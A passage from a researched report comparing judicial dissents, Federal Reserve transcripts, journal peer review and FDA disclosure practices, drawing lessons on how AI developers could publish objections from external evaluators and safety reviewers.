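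They also show how much disagreement there can be even when the dissent rate is low. A hypothetical court has twelve judges, five appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democrats, who sit in random panels of three. Republican appointees favour the conservative side in 70 per cent of political cases, and Democratic appointees in 30 per cent. A judge sitting with two from the other party will disagree with them in about 40 per cent of cases. If such judges write a dissent in only a quarter of those disagreements, about 8 per cent of the court's cases will contain one, which is close to the real figure for published opinions. If they dissented every time they disagreed, the figure would be about 32 per cent.

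The one-in-four figure is an assumption, so the example doesn't show how often real judges stay silent. But it is a good reason not to treat a lack of published dissents as agreement. The same caution applies when an AI model is released without public objection from its reviewers.

Epstein and colleagues measured the extra work by counting words. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when a judge dissented, 41 per cent more than the 3,354 when nobody did. They put the difference at about 20 per cent in their introduction, which does not match these averages. Harder cases could produce both longer opinions and more dissents, but a dissent was still associated with about 1,380 extra words after they controlled for the type of case, the court's workload and whether the judges had reversed the lower court.

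Dissent rates in the regional appeals courts also varied with workload and the number of judges. The rate was about 7 per cent lower where judges had 10 per cent more cases each. It was about 6.5 per cent higher in courts with 10 per cent more judges, perhaps because judges who rarely sit together have less reason to avoid offending each other.

Dissents don't always damage relations, though. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2015), a response by a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, describes that court as very collegial for the previous 20 years, even though it had the second-highest dissent rate of the twelve courts studied, at 4.6 per cent. Its light caseload may explain this, because judges who have time to answer a dissent may not mind it much. Epstein and colleagues' figures show that its judges had the lightest caseload, about half the average. Scalia and Ginsburg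 dissented from each other's opinions for years and remained close friends.

The measured benefits of dissenting were small. In 175 of 206 Supreme Court cases with a single dissenting opinion, the court never cited that opinion again. Appeals judges had a better reason to dissent, because the Supreme Court agreed to review 9.0 per cent of cases with a dissent and only 1.7 per cent of those without. The importance of the cases probably explains some of that gap.

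However, citations miss much of what Ginsburg valued, such as a majority opinion that improved because of a draft dissent, or a law that Congress passed in response to one. They also leave out dissents that judges never published because the majority gave way. Epstein and colleagues suggest that published dissents are usually mistakes, since a judge who could really embarrass the majority would have won a compromise. That seems too strong, because a majority can be badly wrong and still refuse to give way, as in *Dred Scott*. But they are probably right that some of the best objections are never published, and the same may be true when AI companies change a safety report after seeing a reviewer's draft.

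### How far the comparison reaches AI reviewers

Judges who disagree have read the same arguments and evidence. Lawyers outside the court can usually read most of this material too and decide who was right. An external evaluator generally knows less than the developer, which can answer an objection by pointing to tests the evaluator has not seen. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to a court in this respect, because its members read the same reports.

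A judge can vote as well as write a dissent. The majority has to take a draft dissent seriously partly because it could persuade some of them to switch sides. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of 1969 to 1985 in which at least one justice switched sides before publication in 36.6 per cent of cases, though most who switched joined the majority. An external evaluator can only try to persuade the developer or the public. An evaluator therefore loses a larger share of their influence when a developer blocks publication than a judge does when a court bans dissents.

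The biggest difference between Supreme Court justices and AI reviewers is that a justice can criticise colleagues for decades without risking the job. Evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access to the next model, members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms that the company's leadership can decline to renew, and companies can dismiss reviewers on their own staff. In the trilemma's terms, all these reviewers face reappointment by the people they may criticise.

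The EU court keeps its judges' votes secret to hide them from the governments that could punish the judges. Secrecy would not protect AI reviewers in this way, because the developer they have reason to fear reads their objections whether or not the public does. Publishing an objection does give the developer more reason to be angry, since it can drive away customers. But it also lets outsiders notice if the developer stops inviting an evaluator soon after a critical report, and ask why.

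The German arrangement looks like a better example to follow. A developer could promise an evaluator access to every major model for several years and give up the right to end the agreement over what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI could appoint members of its advisory group for one longer term instead of a series of short ones. Neither promise would help much if the developer could leave reviewers in their positions but restrict their access, for example by giving an evaluator three days with each model, so the agreement would also have to specify how much time and information reviewers get.

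A developer that could not drop an evaluator for years would also have more reason to pick a friendly one. Politicians have the same incentive when they choose judges. Germany limits this by requiring a two-thirds majority to elect members of its constitutional court, so a governing party usually needs the opposition's support. AI developers could similarly share the choice of long-term evaluators with an outside body, such as a government institute.

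## Transcripts, signed reviews and candour: the Federal Reserve and scientific journals

Researchers struggle to find out whether publicity makes experts less frank, because they can rarely see what experts say when they expect nobody to read it. The US Federal Reserve made this possible by accident. Members of its interest-rate committee spoke for years believing that no full record of their words survived, then learned that the public would read them. Scientific journals have studied the question deliberately, by telling some referees that their reviews might appear online.

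### How the Federal Reserve came to publish its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks. All of them speak at meetings, but only twelve vote at a time. Under Alan Greenspan, chair from 1987 to 2006, meetings began with members' accounts of the economy, usually prepared in advance. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted. The public already knew how each member voted.

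Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Committee members thought the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but they typed up the discussion first and kept a copy. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, describe how this came out after Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed it to become more open. Most members learned about the typed copies during a conference call on 15 October 1993.

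Greenspan argued against releasing the transcripts. He told Congress that members needed to try out half-formed ideas, and that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting. It formally adopted the same rule for future meetings in February 1995, though members could anticipate this from November 1993.

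Economists call this a natural experiment because an event that no researcher arranged suddenly changed one condition. The committee's move to openness was not a response to poor discussions, and most members did not expect it. Transcripts exist from both periods, so researchers can compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking in private and when they knew they were not. Remarks published after five years will hardly move markets, so any change in behaviour probably comes from members' concern for their reputations.

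### Fewer spoken objections

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts of 72 Federal Reserve meetings from 1989 to 1997 to track whether each speaker disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members were less likely to do so after 1993.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, counted the disagreements in the same data. They compared 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it, left out 1993, and included only members who had a vote at the time.

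| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Spoken dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| – by bank presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| – by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| – by bank presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Members therefore objected aloud in about 15 per cent of cases before the change and 8 per cent after it. Older work on these transcripts contains much higher rates. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, first reported that voting members disagreed aloud with the proposed rate 28 per cent of the time, but corrected this to 11.8 per cent after two other economists noticed an error. Swank and colleagues' counts agree with the corrected figure.

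The economy also changed between the two periods, which could make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Meade and Stasavage controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, and still found a drop in spoken dissent. They also checked the votes. The Fed published these in both periods, so releasing transcripts should have affected what members said but not how they voted. After controlling for other influences, they found no effect on votes.

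This check is less convincing than it sounds, because in the raw counts dissenting votes fell even more steeply than spoken dissents. Members may have had less to disagree about in the later years. Swank and colleagues doubt this, because by their measure the committee faced unexpected turns in the economy at eight meetings after 1993, compared with five before. They suspect that members had begun to settle their differences before the meeting, in which case publishing transcripts could have reduced dissenting votes as well. Either way, it would be unsafe to attribute the whole 44 per cent drop to fear of being quoted.

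### Why experts present a united front

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, explain why committee members who want to seem well informed might hide their disagreements. Competent experts looking at the same question tend to reach the same answer. If two members disagree in public, at least one must be wrong, and outsiders who cannot tell which will think less of both. So members argue freely in private and then all defend the decision. Wanting to seem well informed can also distort the decision. If an unusual choice requires unanimous support, making it suggests that everyone agreed, and members may favour it partly for that reason.

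A small example shows how this could affect a reviewer of Heron, the imaginary model from Northlake. Two reviewers judge whether Heron's filters work. Each is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a guesser, who is right half the time, and neither reviewer knows which they are.

Two experts always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. Both reviewers are experts in a quarter of cases, so they agree in 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8 of cases. A particular reviewer is an expert and agrees with the other in 1/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 3/8 of cases. A reader who sees them agree should therefore give each a (3/8) ÷ (5/8), or 60 per cent, chance of being an expert. If they disagree, the chance is (1/8) ÷ (3/8), or about 33 per cent. Compared with agreement, a visible disagreement lowers each reviewer's reputation for expertise by about 27 percentage points before anyone knows who was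 right.

Suppose one reviewer doubts the filters and the other does not. The doubter thinks that recording the doubt has a 10 per cent chance of getting the filters fixed, and values the fix at 100 points, so the note is worth 10 points. Each percentage point of reputation is worth one point. If Northlake publishes the file without names, readers have a one in five chance of identifying the reviewers.

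| File | Value of recording the doubt | Expected loss of reputation | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Published without names | 10 | 5.3 | +4.7 |
| Published and signed | 10 | 26.7 | −16.7 |

The reviewer records the doubt if the file is private or anonymous, and leaves it out if the file is signed. But publication may make a fix more likely, because customers will ask about the filters. If publication raised the chance of a fix to 30 per cent, the reviewer would gain 30 points from a signed note and lose about 27, and so would sign it. Whether publication silences a reviewer therefore depends partly on whether readers act on the note.

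Readers may also find out later whether the filters worked. In this example, a dissenter who proves right then has a 67 per cent chance of being an expert, and one who proves wrong has no chance. A reviewer with strong evidence therefore has reason to dissent, but one with only a vague worry, who has just heard a confident colleague disagree, would do better to keep quiet.

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) tested a related theory in a laboratory. Committee members received information of varying accuracy, discussed it and voted, under three levels of transparency. Openness made the groups worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting, and affected how often they reached the wrong decision. Participants still revealed more than the theory predicted, perhaps because people are more honest than a model of pure self-interest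 implies, or because they don't work out what they would gain by staying silent. A laboratory can isolate the effect of openness much better than a history of the Fed, but its participants will never meet again and don't have careers at stake.

### More preparation and more caution

Hansen and colleagues thought earlier research had missed a possible benefit, which is that an expert who expects outsiders to read a remark also has a reason to prepare it properly. They used software to measure how much each member spoke, how many numbers each mentioned, how many questions each asked, and which topics each raised. They analysed the discussion of the economy separately from the discussion of interest rates, because members prepared for the economic discussion but had to react to Greenspan in the one on rates.

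The meetings became stiffer after 1993. In the interest-rate discussion, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer remarks and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members also used 45 per cent more numbers. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that colleagues had told him people had begun reading out prepared remarks so that their comments would seem coherent five years later.

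Like any before-and-after comparison, these averages could reflect other changes from the same period. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more to prove, while a recession or a change in editing should affect everyone. Their main analysis included only the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, and it accounted for each person's usual way of speaking.

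Before the change, members used about eight numbers each in the economic discussion. Afterwards, a newcomer's count rose by about four relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, an increase of 48 per cent. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had prepared more.

Newcomers became more cautious when the committee discussed interest rates. Compared with veterans, they made 34 per cent fewer remarks, asked 52 per cent fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. They were also 3.5 per cent more likely to avoid dissenting language, by the software's estimate, but this evidence is weaker than the rest. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of who dissented, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

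As a further check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. If newcomers had already been drifting away from veterans, this false date should have produced similar results, but it produced almost none.

Hansen and colleagues then tried to assess whether the extra preparation outweighed the lost frankness, by measuring whether other members took up the topics a person raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, but they concluded that the benefit was probably at least as large as the harm. That seems a little generous, because a well-prepared speech on wages may get everyone talking about wages even when the speaker thinks the chair is wrong and doesn't say so.

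They suggest publishing the prepared part of a discussion and keeping the exploratory part private. The Bank of England does roughly this. Its committee debates freely on the first day and reads out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day only, with an eight-year delay.

### Where the disagreement went

Greenspan had warned Congress that members would settle matters in private and use the meeting to announce the result. Swank and colleagues think this happened. Meyer said the governors met the day before the full committee and had "a much truer give-and-take" than at the meeting itself. The bank presidents did not attend the governors' meeting, which would explain why spoken dissent fell by 71 per cent among governors and only 29 per cent among presidents.

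The pattern lasted. According to figures in Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of the 76 dissents from 1994 onwards. Meyer joined after the change, however, so his account cannot show that the transcripts caused these conversations. Private meetings also cannot be the whole explanation, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they excluded governors from their analysis.

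*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) suggests that less disagreement need not mean worse advice. Using data from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, the researchers found that publicity reduced governors' disagreement with the chair by about ten percentage points, from 29 per cent, and presidents' by about four. They then built a mathematical model of how members weigh policy, information and reputation, and used it to estimate how often each member gave the right advice.

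Publicity made members less likely to be right in booms but more likely in recessions and overall. Iaryczower and colleagues think members improved mainly because they hid their biases. A member who nearly always wants higher rates looks less competent when the public can see the habit, and so has a reason to look at the evidence again. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the model's assumptions about what the right rate was and what members privately knew.

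The Fed also had other ways of reporting disagreement. Its minutes now come out three weeks after each meeting. They summarise the range of opinion without identifying who held which view, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Come with Me to the FOMC* explained in 1998. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, used software to find signs of disagreement in the minutes that did not appear in the votes. Adding this disagreement to a forecast based on 123 economic and financial series reduced its errors by 4 to 6 per cent. Adding the committee's own statements about risk did not improve the forecast.

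Ortiz and Rodrigo also found that disagreement in the minutes halved after the 1993 change, but the remaining disagreement was about as informative as before. An unsigned summary can therefore include useful information that the official conclusion leaves out. It is less useful for holding individuals to account, since nobody can check whose doubts proved right.

### Signed and published reviews at journals

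Before a scientific journal accepts a paper, its editor asks other researchers, called referees, to look for faults. Referees have traditionally been anonymous, and only the editor and the paper's authors have seen their reports. A referee who criticises a powerful colleague may later need that colleague's support for a job or a grant. Referees' fear of retaliation is therefore closer to that of AI evaluators than central bankers' fear is.

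The best experiment took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, randomly divided papers into two groups. They told referees in one group that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. Referees in the other group also signed, but only the papers' authors would see their reports. The trial therefore tested the effect of a public audience rather than of signing.

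Two editors and the paper's author rated each review from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it belonged to. The groups differed by 0.04 points in the editors' ratings and 0.06 in the authors', which could easily be chance. Referees who expected publication spent about 25 minutes longer on their reviews.

But 55 per cent of the 1,039 referees the journal approached declined to take part. They had not yet been split into groups, so the trial cannot show how many would have declined an ordinary request. The reassuring result comes from referees who were willing to risk publication, and the most nervous ones, whose frankness was most in doubt, had probably already declined.

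Signing also affects referees' willingness to review and what they write. In an earlier *BMJ* trial, in 1999, 35 per cent of referees declined to review when the journal would reveal their names to authors, compared with 23 per cent of those who would stay anonymous. A *British Journal of Psychiatry* trial published by Walsh and colleagues in 2000 found that signed reviews were more courteous and somewhat better, but also more likely to recommend publication. The courtesy is harmless to readers, but the softer recommendations are worrying, because they are what one would expect if referees were withholding criticism.

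*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo and colleagues, 2019) examines 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017, before and during an Elsevier trial in which journals published reports but let referees stay anonymous. Referees accepted about 44 per cent of invitations before the trial and 31 per cent during it, but the decline seems to have started before the trial. Bravo and colleagues found that publication had no significant effect on referees' willingness to review, their recommendations or their speed. Younger referees and those outside universities wrote slightly more positive and objective reports.

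Only 8.1 per cent of the referees agreed to let the journals print their names. Bravo and colleagues therefore concluded that publishing reports does no harm as long as referees can remain anonymous. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the journals over those years may have affected the results, but they probably don't explain why so few referees signed.

Most journals that have since begun publishing reviews have followed this approach. *Nature* announced in June 2025 that it would publish referees' reports and authors' replies with all newly submitted research papers it accepts, but let referees stay anonymous. *eLife* publishes reviews of every paper it sends to referees, including unfavourable reviews. The *BMJ* goes further and publishes signed reviews.

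### How far this applies to AI evaluators

Publicity led Federal Reserve newcomers to bring more data and *BMJ* referees to take more time, and it would probably improve AI evaluators' preparation too. An evaluator who expects other specialists to check a report has the same incentive to prepare well, and another half hour's work is trivial compared with the importance of the decision to release a model.

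The journals' success with anonymity probably does not carry over to AI releases. A journal can choose among thousands of referees, but so few organisations test unreleased AI models that outsiders could usually guess which one wrote a report. Readers had a one in five chance of identifying the reviewers in the example above, and for most AI evaluations the chance would be closer to certainty.

Refusals would also do more damage than they did at the *BMJ*, which could replace the referees who declined, because a developer may find nobody else who can test a model for a rare kind of danger. However, organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already publish under their own names and depend on a public reputation for independence, so they have less reason to refuse than a university scientist who reviews papers as an unpaid favour. Individual staff at a developer are in a weaker position,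 particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

None of these studies measured the fear of losing access. A Federal Reserve governor's full term is 14 years and a bank president's is five, so members who spoke less after 1993 were mostly protecting their reputations. An AI evaluator also has to worry about being invited to review the next model. Suppose that recording a doubt about Heron brings an additional expected loss of eight points because Northlake may not invite the reviewer back. Northlake reads the private file too, so a private note is worth only two points, and the anonymous published one is no longer worth writing.

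The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests that delaying publication is a poor way to protect frankness. Members changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. An AI model may be obsolete within one year, so a delay long enough to reassure reviewers would make their objections useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

It makes more sense to publish a reviewer's finished opinion and leave the earlier discussion private, as the Bank of England does. An evaluator could then ask naive questions, test a suspicion on the developer's engineers and drop it if they had a good answer. The opinion would contain what the evaluator still believed afterwards. A developer could still settle an awkward point by telephone before the evaluator wrote anything down, and readers would have no way to know.

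## Drug regulators that publish votes, transcripts and reviewer disagreements

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. This review is a closer parallel to an AI release than a court case or an interest-rate decision is, because the company has run most of the tests itself, specialists from different fields check them, and the application contains many trade secrets. The main difference is that a government agency makes the final decision.

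The law requires the FDA to publish its reviewers' disagreements when it approves a new drug, but when it rejected one, it used to keep its reasons confidential and let the company decide how much to tell the public.

### Votes at an open meeting

FDA staff review every drug application. For some drugs, the agency also asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The committee meets in public, hears from the staff and the company, discusses the evidence and often votes on questions the FDA writes. The FDA publishes briefing papers before the meeting and a transcript afterward. This publicity may make members more guarded, as it did at the Federal Reserve, but it lets the public see the committee's advice before the FDA decides.

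The public also learns how each member voted. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) generally rules out secret ballots so that people can connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. The members' names and votes are read aloud shortly after the vote.

The same guidance changed the order of voting. Members had been voting one after another, and Susan Wood, a former FDA official, wrote at the time that each member commented and voted "in the context of the previous votes". The FDA worried that early votes could sway later ones, perhaps without the voters noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. A remark halfway through could also change how the remaining members understood the question, so that members ended up answering different questions.

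A simple model of herding shows how much voting order could matter. Each of eleven members has a private opinion about a drug, with a 70 per cent chance of being right. If they all vote at once, the majority will be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If they vote in turn, give each earlier vote the same weight as their own opinion, and follow their own opinion in a tie, the majority will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If the first two members vote yes, for example, a third who privately leans towards no will vote yes too, because two opinions outweigh one, and so will everyone after that. The vote can then look unanimous even though several members privately disagreed.

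The FDA recommends that advisory committee members vote simultaneously, by raising hands, holding up cards or writing their votes down. The chair should draw out everyone's concerns beforehand and allow no discussion of the question during the vote. Members can explain their votes afterwards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could easily adopt simultaneous voting. A member with a vague worry would then have to commit to an answer before seeing the votes of more confident colleagues. Members could still fear being seen to disagree, since their names would come out afterwards.

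A public record of votes also lets outsiders check how often an agency follows its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 207 votes on initial approvals between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's decision differed from the vote in 25 cases, or 12 per cent. In 20 of these it approved the drug after a negative vote, and in the other five it never approved the drug despite a positive vote. Outsiders could not make a similar count for OpenAI's advisory group.

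### Disagreements among the FDA's own staff

Committee members are outsiders, but a 2007 law also covers disagreements among FDA staff. The law, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, requires the FDA to publish a set of documents called an action package within 30 days of approving a new kind of drug. The package must include a summary review that notes any disagreements within the review team and explains how the team resolved them. A senior official who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review or an addendum. Neither managers nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final, so nobody can soften its objections later.

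MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the packages for all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one disagreement in 42 of them, or 24 per cent. Some packages contained more than one kind:

| Subject of the disagreement | Packages | Share of all 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve the drug | 12 | 6.9% |
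| Which patients it was for | 10 | 5.7% |
| Conditions of approval, such as safety warnings, later studies or the wording of the label | 35 | 20.1% |

Most of the disagreements were therefore about how to release a drug safely, and a yes-or-no vote on approval would not have recorded them. An AI reviewer might similarly accept a release but want stronger filters or fewer initial users.

The FDA attached a safety plan or a requirement for further study to 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute. The objections may have led to these precautions, but MacGregor and colleagues did not compare the 12 drugs with the rest. They also could not count unrecorded disagreements.

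Only about 12 per cent of the recorded disagreements were between reviewers in the same discipline. The rest were between disciplines or involved the agency's leadership. This is a good reason to record what each specialty concluded, because a statistician's doubts can easily be lost in a document that a physician writes for the whole team.

The FDA used to post a separate review from each discipline, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that took the agency to court over its drug reviews. In June 2019 the agency announced that it had begun to combine these into one integrated review. MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the FDA would continue to publish disagreements as the law requires.

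The FDA's template for integrated reviews has places for differences of opinion in both the executive summary and the main assessment. But when a team writes one document, the dissenter may have to negotiate the wording of the dissent with the people who rejected it. Readers of separate reviews could see the objection in the objector's own words.

FDA staff aim for what the agency calls alignment. Under *MAPP 4151.8* (2025), an internal FDA procedure, reviewers can align with a decision that differs from their own recommendation, as long as the person deciding has considered every view. This is a sensible way to get a decision carried out, but publishing only that everyone was aligned would be misleading, so the record also needs to include the original recommendations.

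### Divergent positions in Europe

The European Medicines Agency advises the European Commission, which decides whether a medicine can be sold across the European Union. Member states nominate most of the experts on the agency's committee on human medicines. Under European law, the committee must try to reach a consensus. If it can't, its opinion must include the majority's position and any divergent positions, with the reasons for each. The dissenting members sign their statement, and the agency publishes it with its assessment of the medicine.

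The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, never reveals that a judge disagreed. The drug committee's members serve renewable three-year terms, so they have no more job security than the court's judges, yet their dissents are public. One possible reason is that the committee gives scientific advice, which people need to be able to check, whereas a court mainly needs people to accept its rulings.

The European Medicines Agency must also publish its reasons for refusing a medicine. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Informatics News, 2015) pointed this out when the FDA still kept its own reasons confidential.

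### Aducanumab, from briefing papers to congressional inquiry

Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two large trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Patients who took a high dose in EMERGE declined more slowly than those who took a placebo, but ENGAGE failed. Biogen argued that patients in ENGAGE had received too little of the effective dose.

The FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether one successful trial of Biogen's aducanumab was enough, and the public could read about the disagreement before the advisory committee met. In its briefing document, the agency called the positive results from the EMERGE trial persuasive, despite the failure of the ENGAGE trial. According to the Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*, the statistical reviewers dissented in the same document and called for another trial.

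The committee met on 6 November 2020 in a public, seven-hour webcast (Alzheimer Europe, *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*). Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, argued that the positive result did not hold up to scrutiny. The last slide of his review included the phrase "compellingly conflicting phase 3 evidence" (NeurologyLive, *Aducanumab Approval Not Recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*). Committee members repeatedly referred to his review in their questions and comments, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*.

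The committee then voted on four questions. BioSpace (2020) reported the first two results, NeurologyLive the third, and BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) the fourth.

| Question, in simpler words | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is EMERGE, taken on its own, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller study support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
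| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering the other studies too, can EMERGE be the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The published wording of the questions is almost as informative as the votes. The first question in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) was about EMERGE alone, so members had to set aside ENGAGE, the trial that failed. Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that several members objected to how the FDA had framed the questions. The FDA and Biogen had also combined their views in one briefing document, and some members found it hard to tell whose view they were reading. An AI developer that published its reviewers' votes would need to publish the questions too, since it could get a more favourable vote by asking a narrower question.

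A month after the meeting, Public Citizen (2020) complained to the FDA and asked the health department's inspector general to investigate, arguing that the FDA had worked too closely with Biogen to judge the drug independently. It cited the joint briefing document and Biogen's press releases as evidence of the collaboration.

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab reduced amyloid, a protein in the brain. The committee's four votes had not covered whether that reduction was a good enough reason to approve the drug. Readers could see this from the full voting questions, but the vote totals alone might have led them to think that the FDA had rejected the committee's answer to the question it was deciding. In a memo to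 the committee's chair on the day of the approval, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) thanked the members for their candid discussion.

The 30-day rule gave the agency until 7 July to publish its reviews. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* describes how FDA reviewers used the reviews to answer the committee's criticisms at length, partly by citing data on two other experimental Alzheimer's drugs. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aducanumab could therefore read Massie's argument, the committee's response and the agency's reply, which is much more than a hospital can usually learn about a dispute over an AI model.

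Some of the record came out only in December 2022, when the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees published internal documents as part of their *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). These included minutes of two meetings in spring 2021 at which a senior FDA council discussed the drug, and an internal review of the agency's dealings with Biogen. The documents published earlier had given outsiders a good idea of what to ask about, but only a congressional investigation obtained the rest.

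### The letters the FDA kept secret

When the FDA decides it cannot approve an application as it stands, it explains why in a complete response letter. The company can often fix the problems and apply again. For decades, the FDA treated a letter about an unapproved drug as confidential, and the company decided what to tell the public.

In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read the secret letters, compared them with the companies' press releases. They divided 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into 687 statements and checked which ones the companies had mentioned.

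| What the FDA wrote | Number in the letters | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among patients who took the drug | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13, nothing in the press release matched the letter. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release in 24 cases, or 39 per cent.

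In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015), Karst and Torrente, two lawyers who write about the FDA, objected that these numbers lacked context. Lurie and colleagues did not report how many of the 687 statements were important, how many letters mattered to investors, or how many companies had a legal duty to inform shareholders. Some companies also disclosed more in filings to the securities regulator than in press releases. Karst and Torrente regarded the study as advocacy by an agency that had wanted for years to publish the letters.

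The 14 per cent figure is a poor measure of how misleading the companies were, since a press release can reasonably leave out dozens of small points. But if the companies had mainly left out trivia, they would probably have disclosed a much larger share of the statements about safety and effectiveness, and they did not. Their failure to mention deaths is even harder to excuse, although it concerns only seven letters.

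Companies also rarely disclose refusals at an earlier stage, when the FDA decides that an application is too incomplete to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the 644 reasons for them.

These studies are a reason not to rely on developers to summarise reviewers' objections, since developers have the same motive as drug companies to leave things out. System cards are more serious documents than press releases, and Anthropic did publish Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. But researchers cannot measure how much AI developers omit without seeing the original reviews.

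### An unsteady change of policy

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, supported publication at first and then decided against it. He later said this was because removing confidential material from the letters would have taken too many staff, not because of industry's objections.

In July 2025 the FDA posted about 200 letters that were already public. On 4 September it released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them. This was the first time the public could see letters about drugs the agency had not gone on to approve, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025).

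Lawyers for the industry questioned whether the agency was allowed to release the letters. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) argued that the releases appeared to break the FDA's own confidentiality rules. A lawyer from the same firm later said that publication could hinder discussion between the agency and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*. This would also be a chilling effect, but on applicants, who might become less frank.

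The policy then became erratic. The FDA paused the releases in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by a supporter of publication. The agency confirmed the pause in July and started publishing again days later. In October it restated its commitment to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), citing the 2015 study. By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). The FDA has also planned a formal regulation that would let it release letters proactively, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. That regulation might settle the legal argument.

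### Removing the secret and keeping the objection

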